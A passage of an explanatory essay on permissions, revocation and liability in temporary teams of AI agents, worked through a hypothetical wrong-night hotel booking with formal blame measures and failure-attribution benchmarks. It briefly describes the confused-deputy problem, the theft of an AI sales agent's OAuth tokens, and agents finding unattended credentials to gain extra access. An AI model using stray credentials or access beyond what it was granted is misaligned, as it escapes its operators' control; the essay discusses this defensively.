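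The O'Reilly article proposes that tokens should include the purpose of a task and a record of each delegation, so that a company can trace an action back to a human decision. Its author has a stake in the idea because he or she is developing such a protocol, the Agent Identity Protocol. The record could expose a request with no valid mandate behind it. However, it would show only that the authority came from the airline, not that every agent had understood the airline correctly, so the date in the hotel case would still be wrong even with a complete record.

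Access can also spread without any token. In another of the article's examples, a finance assistant with access to customer transactions asks a second agent to summarize them. The second agent can now use the records, although no access rule gave it permission. The lead agent could pass on access in the same way by sending the hotel agent a passenger list that includes phone numbers and medical needs.

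No single safeguard prevents a confused deputy. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarizes the advice on this problem in NIST's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and colleagues, October 2026). A company should record who delegated what, give each agent as little access as possible, and keep the rules about what an agent may do separate from the agent's own decisions. It should also use predictable software to decide on access, since persuasive text that can influence a language model can't change the result of comparing two numbers.

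### Ending permissions when the team dissolves

Ending an agent's authority is different from switching the agent off. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) notes that different parties can hold these two powers. At 20:00, the airline can shut down its lead agent, but it can't shut down the hotel and payment agents, only withdraw the authority it gave them. Shutting down the lead agent doesn't cancel its tokens, so a copy in a log file may still work.

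A permission ends when it expires or when someone revokes it. Expiry needs no message, so a permission set to expire at 20:00 ends then even if the airline's systems are down. But if the duty manager notices the wrong date at 19:20, waiting for expiry leaves 40 minutes in which an agent could pay. She needs to revoke the permission at once, and the bank needs to know she has done so. If the bank checks only the token's signature and expiry time, it won't detect the revocation. If it downloads a list of revoked tokens every five minutes, a revoked token may keep working for up to five minutes.

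#### Sub-agents the lead agent did not know of

Suppose the hotel agent has passed part of its authority to a local booking agent without telling the lead agent. If they use capability tokens, the booking agent's permission will still expire automatically by 20:00, because no holder can extend the original deadline. The airline can also revoke the lead agent's token early. If the bank checks every link in the chain for revocation, it will then reject all permissions derived from that token, including those held by agents the airline doesn't know about.

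Removing only the local agent is harder. Karp (2026) points out that revoking a delegation in the middle of a chain takes more information than deciding whether to accept a request. He suggests giving each delegate an identifier that doesn't reveal who it is. The hotel agent's company could then keep its supplier secret, and the airline could tell the bank which link to reject. Each delegator could still hold its own delegate responsible.

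Token exchange needs more care because it creates a separate token. If the airline's server gave the local agent a token that lasts until 22:00, that token might still work after the lead agent's token is revoked. The server should therefore record which token each new one came from, never let a new token expire later than the original, and revoke related tokens together.

#### Actions already under way

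Bucci and Lu note that someone may revoke a permission while an agent is using it. They regard this as unavoidable and want companies to decide in advance whether such actions may finish and how to record them. Suppose a permission ends at 20:00, and the bank receives a request two seconds before then but would make the transfer three seconds after. If the bank checks the permission only when the request arrives, the payment goes through. For a non-refundable booking, it should check again immediately before the transfer. The contracts between the companies should specify who pays if a transfer still goes through after the permission ends.

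Ending all permissions at 20:00 can also cause harm. If the team has reserved refundable rooms, someone may need to cancel them later in the evening, and an agent whose permissions have all expired can't do this. Permission to cancel should therefore pass to the duty manager or last longer than permission to buy.

#### Credentials left behind

NIST warns that agents may find credentials nobody is looking after and use them to gain more access. Thieves can do this too. *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here*, by Larry Kovalsky of the security company Netskope, describes an example. In August 2025, attackers stole OAuth tokens belonging to Drift, an AI sales chat agent connected to its customers' Salesforce accounts, and used them to take data from more than 700 organisations. The tokens gave broad access that companies rarely reviewed. Earlier expiry and narrower permissions would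 have limited how long the stolen tokens worked and what they gave access to. Drift was a permanent service, but a token left over from a temporary team would be just as useful to a thief if it still worked and gave similar access.

Cybersecurity agencies in the United States and allied countries published guidance on AI agents in May 2026. According to Kovalsky, they tell organisations to find out what an agent can reach before granting it access, and to check again as its reach changes. For a temporary team, the obvious time for a last check is when it dissolves. The airline should then invalidate the remaining tokens but keep a record of the mandates in case it needs evidence.

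### Short lifetimes and repeated approval

A token that expires after five minutes is of little use to a thief who finds it the next day, and the airline can end the agent's authority by not renewing the token. But if a person had to approve each renewal, four agents working from 17:00 to 20:00 would need 144 approvals, or one every 75 seconds, which is too many for anyone to examine properly.

A user who gets constant requests from an agent learns to click "Allow" just to keep the work moving. NIST calls this "consent fatigue" and compares it to an attack in which criminals send someone so many login prompts that the person eventually accepts one. When a user approves an agent's requests this way, the log shows a human approval for every step, although the user made no real decision.

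The airline can avoid most of this by giving the mandate and the token different lifetimes. The mandate lasts until 20:00, and the server automatically renews each five-minute token while the mandate is valid. If the duty manager withdraws the mandate at 19:20, the last tokens expire by 19:25. This is a good compromise for routine work, provided the server is reliable. If the server fails, every agent loses its permission within five minutes. For searches and refundable bookings, the airline could accept longer token lifetimes to reduce this risk.

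Automatic renewal doesn't check whether the work still makes sense, so it would have renewed the permission to book the wrong night. The duty manager would therefore still have to approve the non-refundable payment herself. The Biometric Update article recommends that the record state exactly what the person saw and that the approval cover nothing else. For higher-risk requests, the person should confirm with something the agent can't produce, such as a fingerprint. NIST also mentions approved "flight plans", in which a person agrees to a set of actions in advance. Either method could have let the duty manager spot the wrong date, provided she also saw the flight date.

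### The state of the standards

Companies can already build many of these controls, but no settled standard exists for combining them across a team of agents. In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). In it, the NCCoE asked how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, how delegation should work, how to restrict an agent's access when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do, and whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for a task.

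Booth and colleagues proposed building on existing standards where possible. OAuth would handle permissions, and SPIFFE, a system for identifying running programs, could give agents identities. SCIM could create, update and revoke those identities across different systems. Their paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

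NIST has since made progress on some of the parts. In September, NIST (2026) finalized its guidelines for protecting tokens from misuse. The ten design tenets followed in October. They treat each agent as having its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, with access that is minimal, temporary and revocable. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't yet satisfy all ten, Biometric Update reports. The NCCoE plans demonstrations and a practical guide, but its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments to help it draft a project description. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI.)

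The Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry body, works more directly on delegation between organisations. Its *Trusted AI Agents* working group has a task force on delegated authority, whose reports are still drafts. One of them, *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, starts from the claim that delegated authority fails when an agent acts, not when someone issues the permission. The hotel booking supports this, since the airline's mandate was sound and the trouble began when the lead agent used it.

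The NCCoE's first project will focus on agents inside organisations, which can control them more closely, and will leave out external agents from untrusted sources. The airline might trust the bank and the hotel agent's company, but it doesn't control their agents, so guidance for a single organisation would cover only part of the team. For now, the three companies would have to agree among themselves which token format to use, who tracks joint spending and how quickly a revocation must take effect.

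## Working out each agent's responsibility for an outcome

At 23:00 the airline has lost €18,000. Every payment request stayed within the permissions of the agent that made it, so the permissions can't show which agent was responsible. An agent's responsibility for an outcome depends on what its conduct contributed to that outcome. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several ways to measure this contribution, but they measure different things, and none determines who should pay.

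### The problem of many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in government. So many officials contribute to a policy, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or by blaming everyone. Thompson rejected both and preferred to ask what each official had caused, and whether ignorance or compulsion excused it.

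Van de Poel, Royakkers and Zwart (2015), in *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, use "the problem of many hands" more narrowly, for cases in which a group is responsible for an outcome but none of its members is. This is different from a case in which a member is responsible but investigators can't identify it. Better evidence would help investigators find a responsible member only if there is one.

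Both of the usual responses fit the hotel case badly, because the lead agent was not the only one that failed and the payment agent had no duty to check dates.

### Degree of responsibility

A common test of causation is whether the outcome would have happened anyway if the agent had acted differently. The test fails when there are more causes than the outcome needed. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, no single voter made the difference, yet the votes clearly caused the victory. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, deal with this by asking how many other things would have to change before the agent's act made the difference. If k is the smallest number of such changes, the agent's degree of responsibility is

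1 / (1 + k).

An act that isn't a cause of the outcome has degree 0. In the 11–0 vote, five other voters would have to switch sides before a given voter's switch could change the result, so k is 5 and each voter has degree 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, each of the six winning voters has degree 1 because any of them could have changed the result alone.

In the hotel case, the lead agent wrote the wrong date, the hotel agent accepted it, and the checking agent raised no objection. Suppose the lead agent would have corrected the date if either of the others had questioned it. Each of the three failures was then necessary for the loss, so k is 0 for all three agents and each has degree 1.

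The degree measures how close an agent came to deciding the outcome on its own, not its share of the loss. The three degrees in the hotel case add up to 3, so charging each agent its degree times the loss would collect €54,000 for an €18,000 mistake. Chockler and Halpern admit that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. They also point out that the only voter in a 1–0 election has the same degree as each winning voter in a 100–99 election, although most people would feel that responsibility is more spread out in the larger election.

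The measure also does not depend on whether an agent did anything wrong. The loss would not have happened without the transfer, so the payment agent has degree 1 too, even though its instructions allowed the payment and it had no way to know that the night was wrong.

The way a team makes decisions also affects each agent's degree of responsibility. Suppose three checking agents approve payments by majority vote, and all three overlook the date. One objection would not have stopped the payment, so each has degree 1/2. If any of them could have stopped the payment alone, each would have degree 1. Voting makes each agent look less responsible, even though the agents made the same mistake in both cases.

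### What an agent could foresee

Chockler and Halpern assume in their formula that the facts are known. To allow for uncertainty, they define a "degree of blame", which is the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected, given what it knew before it acted. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle has a live bullet. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If none of them knows who has it, and each thinks every rifle equally likely, all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

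Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, also consider what acting differently would have cost. Let p be the probability of the bad outcome given what the agent did, and q the probability if it had done something else. Let c be the extra cost of the alternative, or 0 if the alternative was no more expensive. The degree of blameworthiness relative to that alternative is

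max(0, p − q) × (N − c) / N,

where N is a number larger than the cost of any available action. A larger N makes cost matter less. The agent's overall blameworthiness is the highest result among its alternatives.

Invented probabilities and costs can show how the formula works, since the hotel case doesn't supply any. Suppose the checking agent sees that the date on the request doesn't match the flight number. It should then put the probability of a wasted booking at 80%, and pausing to ask the duty manager would reduce this to 5%. The delay would cost €200 in higher room prices, and N is €1,000. The checking agent's blameworthiness is then 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. If nothing on the request looks wrong and only 2% of dates are mistaken, its blameworthiness is at most 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016. In both versions, the agent stays silent, the loss is the same, and the agent has the same degree of responsibility.

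Choosing N requires judgement. Setting N to €10,000 raises the 0.6 to 0.735. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect N to depend on the situation, so two companies in a dispute could both apply the formula correctly but use different values of N and get different results.

They could also disagree about whose beliefs to use. The lead agent presumably thought its date was correct, so by its own estimate p was low and it deserves almost no blame. But it had the flight details, and by the estimate it should have made from them, its blameworthiness is close to 1, because writing the right date would have taken no extra effort. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow either choice. They argue that a doctor who doesn't know a drug is dangerous because he was too lazy to read the warnings should be judged by what he would have believed if he had read them. The beliefs of language-model agents are hard to establish,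 so a practical standard is what a competent agent with the same information would have expected.

The formula also has to be applied to one outcome at a time. If every hotel in the city had been full on the right night, the passengers would have had no beds whatever date the lead agent wrote. The agent would be to blame for the wasted €18,000, but not for leaving them stranded.

### When every agent expects the others to act

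Judging agents one at a time can miss almost all of a group's blame. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, describe 100 fishermen on a lake whose fish will die out if at least ten of them overfish. Each fisherman correctly expects at least ten others to overfish, so he concludes that his own restraint would change nothing and overfishes too. Each has a degree of blameworthiness close to 0, though together they are clearly to blame.

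The hotel and checking agents could be in a similar position. Suppose 2% of requests have a wrong date, and the hotel agent expects the checking agent to catch 95% of them. By this estimate, accepting dates without question leads to a loss in only one of every 1,000 bookings, so the hotel agent's blameworthiness can't exceed 0.001. If the checking agent relies on the hotel agent in the same way, its blameworthiness is just as low, and neither agent checks the date.

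Friedenberg and Halpern therefore calculate the group's blame first. Their formula has the same form, but it compares what happened with what the members could have achieved by coordinating, and c is the extra cost of coordinating. If the fishermen have no common language, c may be so high that even the group deserves little blame. The airline and the hotel agent's company could have used a single message to agree whose agent would check dates, so their team would be highly blameworthy.

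### Dividing a loss with the Shapley value

To divide a group's blame among its members, Friedenberg and Halpern use the Shapley value, which comes from game theory and can also divide a sum of money. Imagine adding the agents' failures one at a time, in every possible order. An agent's share is the average amount by which the loss grows when its failure is added. As a formula, the share of agent i is

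Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)].

Here n is the number of agents, and the sum covers every group S of the other agents, including the empty group. Each group S has s agents, and v(S) is the loss that would have occurred if only those agents had failed.

In the hotel case, v is €18,000 when all three failures occur and 0 otherwise. An agent therefore changes v only when it joins the group containing both of the others. That group's weight is 2! × 0! / 3! = 1/3, so each agent's share is €6,000.

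Unlike degrees of responsibility, the shares always add up to the loss. Agents whose contributions are interchangeable get equal shares, and an agent that never makes a difference gets nothing. Friedenberg and Halpern describe the Shapley value as the only division that has several desirable properties like these. The table compares the two measures in four versions of the €18,000 booking.

| Situation | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share |
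|---|---|---|
| Three failures, all necessary | 1 each | €6,000 each |
| The lead agent corrects the date only if both other agents object, and neither does | Lead agent 1, the others 1/2 each | Lead agent €12,000, the others €3,000 each |
| Eleven agents approve the booking 11–0 | 1/6 each | About €1,636 each |
| Eleven agents approve the booking 6–5 | 1 for each of the six in favour | €3,000 for each of the six |

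The size of a Shapley share depends on which acts the investigators count, even though it looks more like a bill. If they include the payment, which was also necessary, there are four contributions and each share falls from €6,000 to €4,500. The share also depends on the number of agents. Suppose the investigators leave out the payment, but the hotel agent's company had split its work between two agents that both had to miss the mistake for the same outcome to occur. The company's combined share would be €9,000 instead of €6,000, although its service failed in the same way. A company could therefore reduce its apparent share by merging its agents into one.

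Dividing the money in this way also ignores what each agent knew. The lead agent had the flight details and the hotel agent didn't, but each is assigned €6,000 of the loss. Dividing the group's blameworthiness instead would take knowledge and cost into account, but investigators would need estimates for every possible group of agents, which means eight groups for three agents and more than a million for twenty. Friedenberg and Halpern also limit their definition to one action per agent, whereas members of a real team act many times and respond to one another.

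The law might not divide the loss in proportion to causation. Chockler and Halpern note that under joint and several liability, a principle of American tort law, the victim can recover the whole loss from one wrongdoer if the other has no money.

### Results for which no member is responsible

Some philosophers argue that a group can cause harm for which no member is responsible, even when everyone knows who did what. Braham and van Hees (2011) call this a "responsibility void" and argue that committee decisions can produce one. In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit connect the idea with a paradox of voting.

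Suppose three checking agents must approve a booking if the rooms are for the right night and the hotel has space for all 120 passengers. The team takes a majority vote on each condition.

| | Is it the right night? | Is there space for everyone? | Would this agent approve the booking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

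The team approves the booking because each condition wins a majority, although two of the three agents would reject it. List and Pettit showed in 2002 that no rule that treats all voters alike and all questions alike, including majority voting, can guarantee consistent answers for every combination of individual opinions.

Suppose the booking was for the wrong night. Agents B and C can say that they opposed it. Agent A supported it, but its evidence may have made the night look right. If all three excuses hold, the team approved a bad booking and no member is to blame. List and Pettit respond by holding the group itself responsible, so that its members can't escape responsibility by acting together. That works for a company or committee that continues to exist, but the hotel-booking team has dissolved before anyone discovers the mistake.

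By Chockler and Halpern's measure, all three agents have degree of responsibility 1 for the booking, because changing any one agent's "yes" to "no" on either condition would have blocked it. This includes agent C, which answered both questions correctly if the hotel did have space. The void therefore can't be a lack of causal responsibility by this measure, but it may be that no member deserves blame.

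Even that is less common than the paradox suggests. If the team approves a booking that fails one of the conditions, a majority must have given a wrong answer about that condition. Here agents A and B were both wrong about the night. B opposed the booking on other grounds, but that doesn't excuse its mistake. There is a void only if both had a good excuse, such as false flight records. This reply is weaker for questions without a correct answer, such as whether a hotel is comfortable enough.

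Friedenberg and Halpern's method leaves no responsibility void either, because the members' shares of blame must add up to the group's. Someone who believes such voids exist could reply that the method assumes a group's blame can always be divided among its members, which is the point in dispute.

A more practical reply is that someone chose the voting procedure. With a single vote on the whole booking, the team would have rejected it 2–1. Choosing to vote on each condition isn't necessarily a mistake, since it records the team's reasons. But whoever chose it could have foreseen the paradox and required a final vote before any non-refundable payment. So even if no agent is responsible for the outcome, the people who set up the team may be.

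### How well software finds the agent at fault

All these measures depend on knowing what each agent did and what would have happened otherwise. Agent logs can be too long for a person to read, so researchers are testing whether language models can find the mistake. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang et al., 2025) called this task "automated failure attribution" and introduced a test for it, Who&When, built from failure logs of 127 agent systems. A model reads a log and names the agent at fault and the step where it made the earliest mistake that led to the failure. The best method for finding the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for finding the step was right 14.2% of the time.

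Newer models do better on logs from the same test, according to *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The table gives the paper's results for GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

| Logs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, about 9 steps on average | 57–67% | 43–52% |
| Longer, about 29 steps on average | 57–82% | 25–39% |

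The best model would therefore still identify the wrong agent in nearly one in five of the longer logs, and every model picked the wrong step in most of them. The percentages imply that Zheng and colleagues used only about 63 shorter and 28 longer logs, so small differences between models mean little, and the comparison with 2025 is rough.

Zheng and colleagues also found that models can have more information about a mistake than their answers show. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of small open models as the models read the logs. With one model, Qwen 7B, the classifier found the right step in 48% of the shorter logs, while the model's answers were right at most 14% of the time.

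#### Whether the scores measure real checking

A high score on such a test may not mean that a model can investigate a failure. Many newer tests create failures by inserting an error into a successful run, so the faulty step is known for certain. *Who&When Pro*, for example, contains 12,326 failures made this way. But inserted errors can leave traces that reveal the faulty step. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined 311 of these runs, in which an agent played text games. A simple classifier found the faulty step every time, even though it read each step without seeing the rest of the run. GPT-4.1, an older model, found it in 58.8% of them.

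In almost all of these runs, the agent's written reasoning also stopped right after the inserted error. Models that Xu and Gao trained on the correct answers scored at least 99.7%, but lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when the researchers added reasoning to the later steps. Three models without this training lost at most 9 points on the same test. These results are a reason to be cautious about specialised tools such as *AgenTracer*, a small model trained partly on inserted errors. It outperformed much larger general models on Who&When by up to 18.18%.

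On another test, Xu and Gao separated inserted errors from mistakes that agents had made on their own. A classifier that used only the words of the current step found 65.7% of the inserted errors but 20% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 and the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro each found 54.5% of the natural errors. The test included only 55 natural errors, but they resemble the hotel mistake more closely than inserted errors do.

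The scoring rule can also reward indiscriminate blame. On a test that asks for all the faulty agents in a conversation, accusing every agent scored 49.2% when partial credit was given, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50%. When only fully correct lists counted, accusing every agent scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%.

#### Disagreement about the right answer

People don't always agree on which step was at fault either. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three people independently marked the decisive mistake in each failed run. Their agreement was 0.91 for runs averaging 29 steps but 0.67 for programming runs averaging 120 steps, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. A model's score on long logs therefore depends partly on which person's judgment was used as the correct answer.

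Some disagreement comes from having to name a single culprit. In the hotel case, the earliest mistake is the lead agent's date, so software that named the lead agent would get full marks. But the hotel and checking agents also have degree 1, and the airline may learn more from asking why neither objected. *LongRCA Bench* (2026), a collection of 1,140 failures, distinguishes between introducing an error, passing it on and failing to correct it. In one example, agents repeatedly check a travel budget and correct an arithmetic error, but never notice that the lodging total for two nights is the price of only one.

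#### Testing a cause by running the team again

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. They argue that someone who only reads a log can't distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely happened alongside it. They want investigators to restore the system to an earlier moment, change only the suspected cause, and let it continue. The airline could restore its team to the moment before the booking, correct the date and see whether the passengers get rooms. It could also leave the date wrong and add an objection from the checking agent, to test the assumption that the lead agent would have listened. Repeated runs would give estimates of p and q for the blameworthiness formula.

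Restoring a system accurately is difficult because a saved copy can leave out something that affects later behavior. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, and continued from each saved copy. Runs continued from the same state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved copies left out the position of the random-number generator, and restoring it removed every difference. The final results were the same throughout. The experiment used a fixed procedure instead of a language model, so it shows that this kind of error can happen, but not how often it happens in real investigations.

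The airline also can't restore the other companies' agents or the vacancies that hotels had at 19:00. It could run a simulation with stand-ins for those agents, but the result would partly depend on how closely they resembled the real ones.

Software is better at finding the cause of a failure when investigators can run the original programs. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes a judge that runs code and tests to sort programming agents' failures by cause. On the same scale from chance to perfect agreement, it scored 0.833 for agreement with human experts, compared with 0.929 among the experts themselves. Weaker judges tended to attribute agents' mistakes to the task. The approach suits programming because investigators can rerun the same test, which they can't do with, for example, an earlier search for hotel rooms.

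For now, software is useful for finding the steps a person should examine first, but it is not reliable enough to decide a dispute between companies, especially if one of them chose the software.

### What a finding about an agent says about people

Suppose the airline proves that its lead agent introduced the wrong date. The duty manager may have given the agent an ambiguous instruction, the developers may have connected it to a calendar in the wrong time zone, or the model may have made a known kind of error. The agent's degree of responsibility is 1 in all three cases, but different people's conduct needs examining in each.

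Chockler and Halpern discuss a child who pokes at a gun's trigger out of curiosity and kills his father. The child has degree of responsibility 1 but may have no blame, because he didn't know what could happen. They add that the father's failure to put on the safety catch might also be a cause. Similarly, when an agent makes a costly mistake, the decision to give it the power to spend money might also be a cause.

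Investigators can apply the same measures to those people. If the airline decided not to compare bookings with its flight records, and the comparison would have stopped the payment, that decision also has degree 1. Whether the people who made it deserve blame depends on what they could foresee and what the comparison would have cost. If they knew that 2% of dates were wrong, the expected loss was €360 for each €18,000 booking, far more than an automatic comparison would probably cost.

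A finding about an agent can still matter to the people who built or run it. If the log shows that the hotel agent never received the flight details, its company has a good answer to the charge that the agent ignored them. If repeated runs show that an objection would have made no difference, the case against the checking agent's developers is weaker. But the same finding could count against the airline, whose lead agent would have ignored a correct warning.

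One wrong date is also weak evidence that a developer was careless, because even a well-tested agent makes some mistakes. A test report from before the booking would be much stronger evidence if it showed that the agent often confused dates and that its developers released it anyway. Software that reads only one evening's log would miss that report.

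## Who answers for the work after the team has dissolved

When the passengers find at 23:00 that they have no rooms, the lead agent has been gone for three hours. Someone still has to explain what went wrong with the booking, cover the cost and prevent a repeat. These jobs may fall to different parties, because the first requires knowing what happened that evening, the second requires money, and the third requires control over how the work is done.

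The passengers and the airline also have separate claims. The passengers want rooms, or their money back if they paid for other rooms. The airline wants to recover its €18,000. A rule that settles one claim may leave the other open.

### Claims that outlive the team

A temporary team of agents is not a legal person. It can't own money, sign a contract or appear in court, so dissolving it at 20:00 cancels no debt. The contracts were between the airline, the hotel agent's company and the bank, and all three organizations still exist the next morning. When its lead agent shuts down, the airline loses a source of evidence, but it can still sue anyone it could have sued before.

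Company law matters if one of the companies also dissolves. Without special rules, owners could escape a debt by closing the company that owed it. A Delaware corporation therefore continues to exist for three years after dissolution so that people can sue it, and its former shareholders may have to pay claims out of what they received when it closed. In England, a court can restore a dissolved company to the register, usually within six years. Restoration doesn't bring back the company's money, so it helps claimants mainly when the company had insurance.

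The airline can use either rule only if it can connect each agent to the company that ran it.

### A named human owner

One answer is to name a person before the team starts, say the duty manager, who will answer for everything it does. The case for this has four premises:

1. After the team dissolves, someone must be left who can explain what it did.
2. If several people share that duty, each can point to the others.
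3. One person can control the team well enough to answer for it fairly.
4. A person who expects to answer for the work takes more care over it.

Someone clearly needs to be able to explain the work after the team has dissolved. A company would also outlast the team, but it relies on its staff to explain what happened, and an airline that has named nobody to do this may spend weeks finding out whom to ask. In IBTimes Australia's *AI Safety for Business*, a former trial lawyer who now builds AI complains that companies often start using an AI tool without asking who approved it and who can switch it off.

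When people share a duty, each can say that another was responsible, as in the problem of many hands. Giving one named person the duty to explain what happened keeps people from passing that duty to each other, but that doesn't mean the named person should take all the blame. If the duty manager explains that the hotel agent's company ignored a warning, the company is still at fault.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares some human operators to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" is a person who is blamed when an automated system they had little control over fails, so that the technology still looks sound.

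One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to two junior pilots who had mostly flown highly automated aircraft. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The controls didn't let either pilot feel what the other was doing. The stall warning stopped when its readings became too extreme, so it started again each time a pilot did the right thing. The plane hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. Airbus knew that ice could block these sensors and had begun to replace them, but American news reports focused on the pilots.

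Under American aviation rules, the pilot in command is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to" the aircraft's operation. Elish objects that software has taken over much of the control while the pilot's responsibility has stayed the same.

She studied press coverage and public perceptions of a few famous accidents, not court judgments, so her work shows that the pattern occurs but not how often. She also describes an exception, in which the press blamed the software after a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. By then, months of inquiry had found the manufacturer at fault, and the technician could not have seen that the machine was malfunctioning. A wasted hotel booking won't attract reporters, but an airline's internal inquiry could still blame the duty manager because she is the nearest human.

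Supporters of named ownership can reply that the owner must have the power to stop the work. They are right, but a stop button alone doesn't give her that power. The duty manager also needs to see the payment request, with both dates, in time to act on it. She can then fairly answer for approving the payment, though not for what went on inside the hotel agent. In the original case she hears nothing until 23:00, so naming her as the owner would only make her take the blame for something she had no chance to prevent.

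Control also determines whether having to answer for the work makes an owner more careful. An owner who can see and stop the work has a reason to look at it closely, but one who can't may just protect herself, for example by refusing every payment on a busy night. A named owner is therefore a good choice to explain the decisions she could have stopped, but not to pay for them, since few duty managers could afford €18,000.

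### The organisation that deployed the lead agent

The airline could afford to pay. It also chose to use a lead agent, set the agent's budget and expected to benefit from the work. It can buy insurance and negotiate with the other companies, while a stranded passenger can do neither. *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes assigning responsibility to whoever is best placed to prevent, monitor or control a risk. For an error by the lead agent, that is often the airline.

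*AI and Liability* (Willison, 2026) quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders, who say the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. A company that hires human writers is liable for their mistakes. If it could avoid liability by using AI, they argue, the law would reward it for replacing the writers.

Courts have so far agreed in several cases about what a company's AI told the public:

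- In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ruled against Air Canada, whose chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions.
- In 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany held two doctors responsible for their company's chatbot, which had allegedly called them specialists in aesthetic medicine. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that the court banned the false claims but allowed an appeal.
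- In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. According to Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, it rejected the defence that users can check the information for themselves.

The Hamm ruling also comes close to the idea of a named owner, because the two doctors were the company's managing directors. Unlike Elish's pilots, they had authority over the company and could have removed the chatbot.

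DLA Piper sees a possible trend towards holding companies strictly liable for what their own chatbots tell consumers, but cautions that neither the Canadian nor the Hamm case came from a high-level court. In all three cases, a single company ran the system and offered it to the public. The cases support the passengers' claim against the airline, but that claim is strong even without them, because European law requires an airline to provide hotel rooms when a cancellation strands passengers overnight.

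The rulings help less with the airline's own loss. If the organisation that deployed the lead agent always bears the whole cost, the airline pays for the hotel agent's mistakes as well as its own. The hotel agent's company could then save money by not checking the agent's work.

### Each operator along the chain of contracts

Tomašev and colleagues proposed in February 2026 that liability should follow the contracts, so that each agent answers to the agent that hired it for the whole task, including any part it subcontracted. Building work often follows the same principle. If a new roof leaks, the homeowner claims from the main contractor, who then claims from the roofer.

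Suppose the hotel agent hires a local booking agent. The airline has no contract with the local agent's operator and can't inspect the local agent's work, so the hotel agent must check that work and send the lead agent a signed confirmation with its own result. Because agents own nothing, claims for losses are made against their operators. If the local agent causes a loss, the airline claims from the hotel agent's operator, which then claims from the local agent's operator.

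#### Liability firebreaks

In a long chain of agents, the human who set the original task can't be expected to check an agent many steps away. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest "liability firebreaks", which are points fixed in advance by contract. At each one, an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens downstream or stop and ask the human principal for fresh authority. An agent that accepts liability in effect insures the user against failures by other agents.

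In the hotel case, the obvious place for one is just before the non-refundable payment. An agent can accept liability only if its company has authorized it to, much as an employee needs permission to sign a contract. The company would also charge for the risk. If it expects its subcontractors to ruin one booking in 100, promising to cover €18,000 costs it an average of €180 per booking, or €1.50 a room.

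This promise would not have helped the airline in the original case. It covers mistakes by agents further down the chain, but the wrong date came from the lead agent. Stopping to ask might have helped, because the duty manager could have noticed the date. But her approval would also have moved some of the responsibility back to her. If consent fatigue had led her to approve the request unread, the firebreak would have made her the moral crumple zone that Tomašev and colleagues warn against.

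#### When an operator can't pay or can't be found

Now suppose the lead agent asks for the right night, but the local booking agent enters the wrong one. The table shows what happens to the airline's €18,000 claim if there is a problem with one of the two operators.

| Problem | With the local agent's operator | With the hotel agent's company |
|---|---|---|
| It is insolvent | The hotel agent's company repays the airline and recovers little or nothing | The airline recovers only a fraction of its loss |
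| Nobody can identify it | The hotel agent's company repays the airline and has no one to claim from | The airline has no one to claim from |

The proposal works well if the problem is at the end of the chain. The hotel agent's company chose the local agent and could have asked for a deposit, so it is reasonable for that company to bear the loss. The prospect of that loss gives the company a reason to avoid agents whose operators it can't identify.

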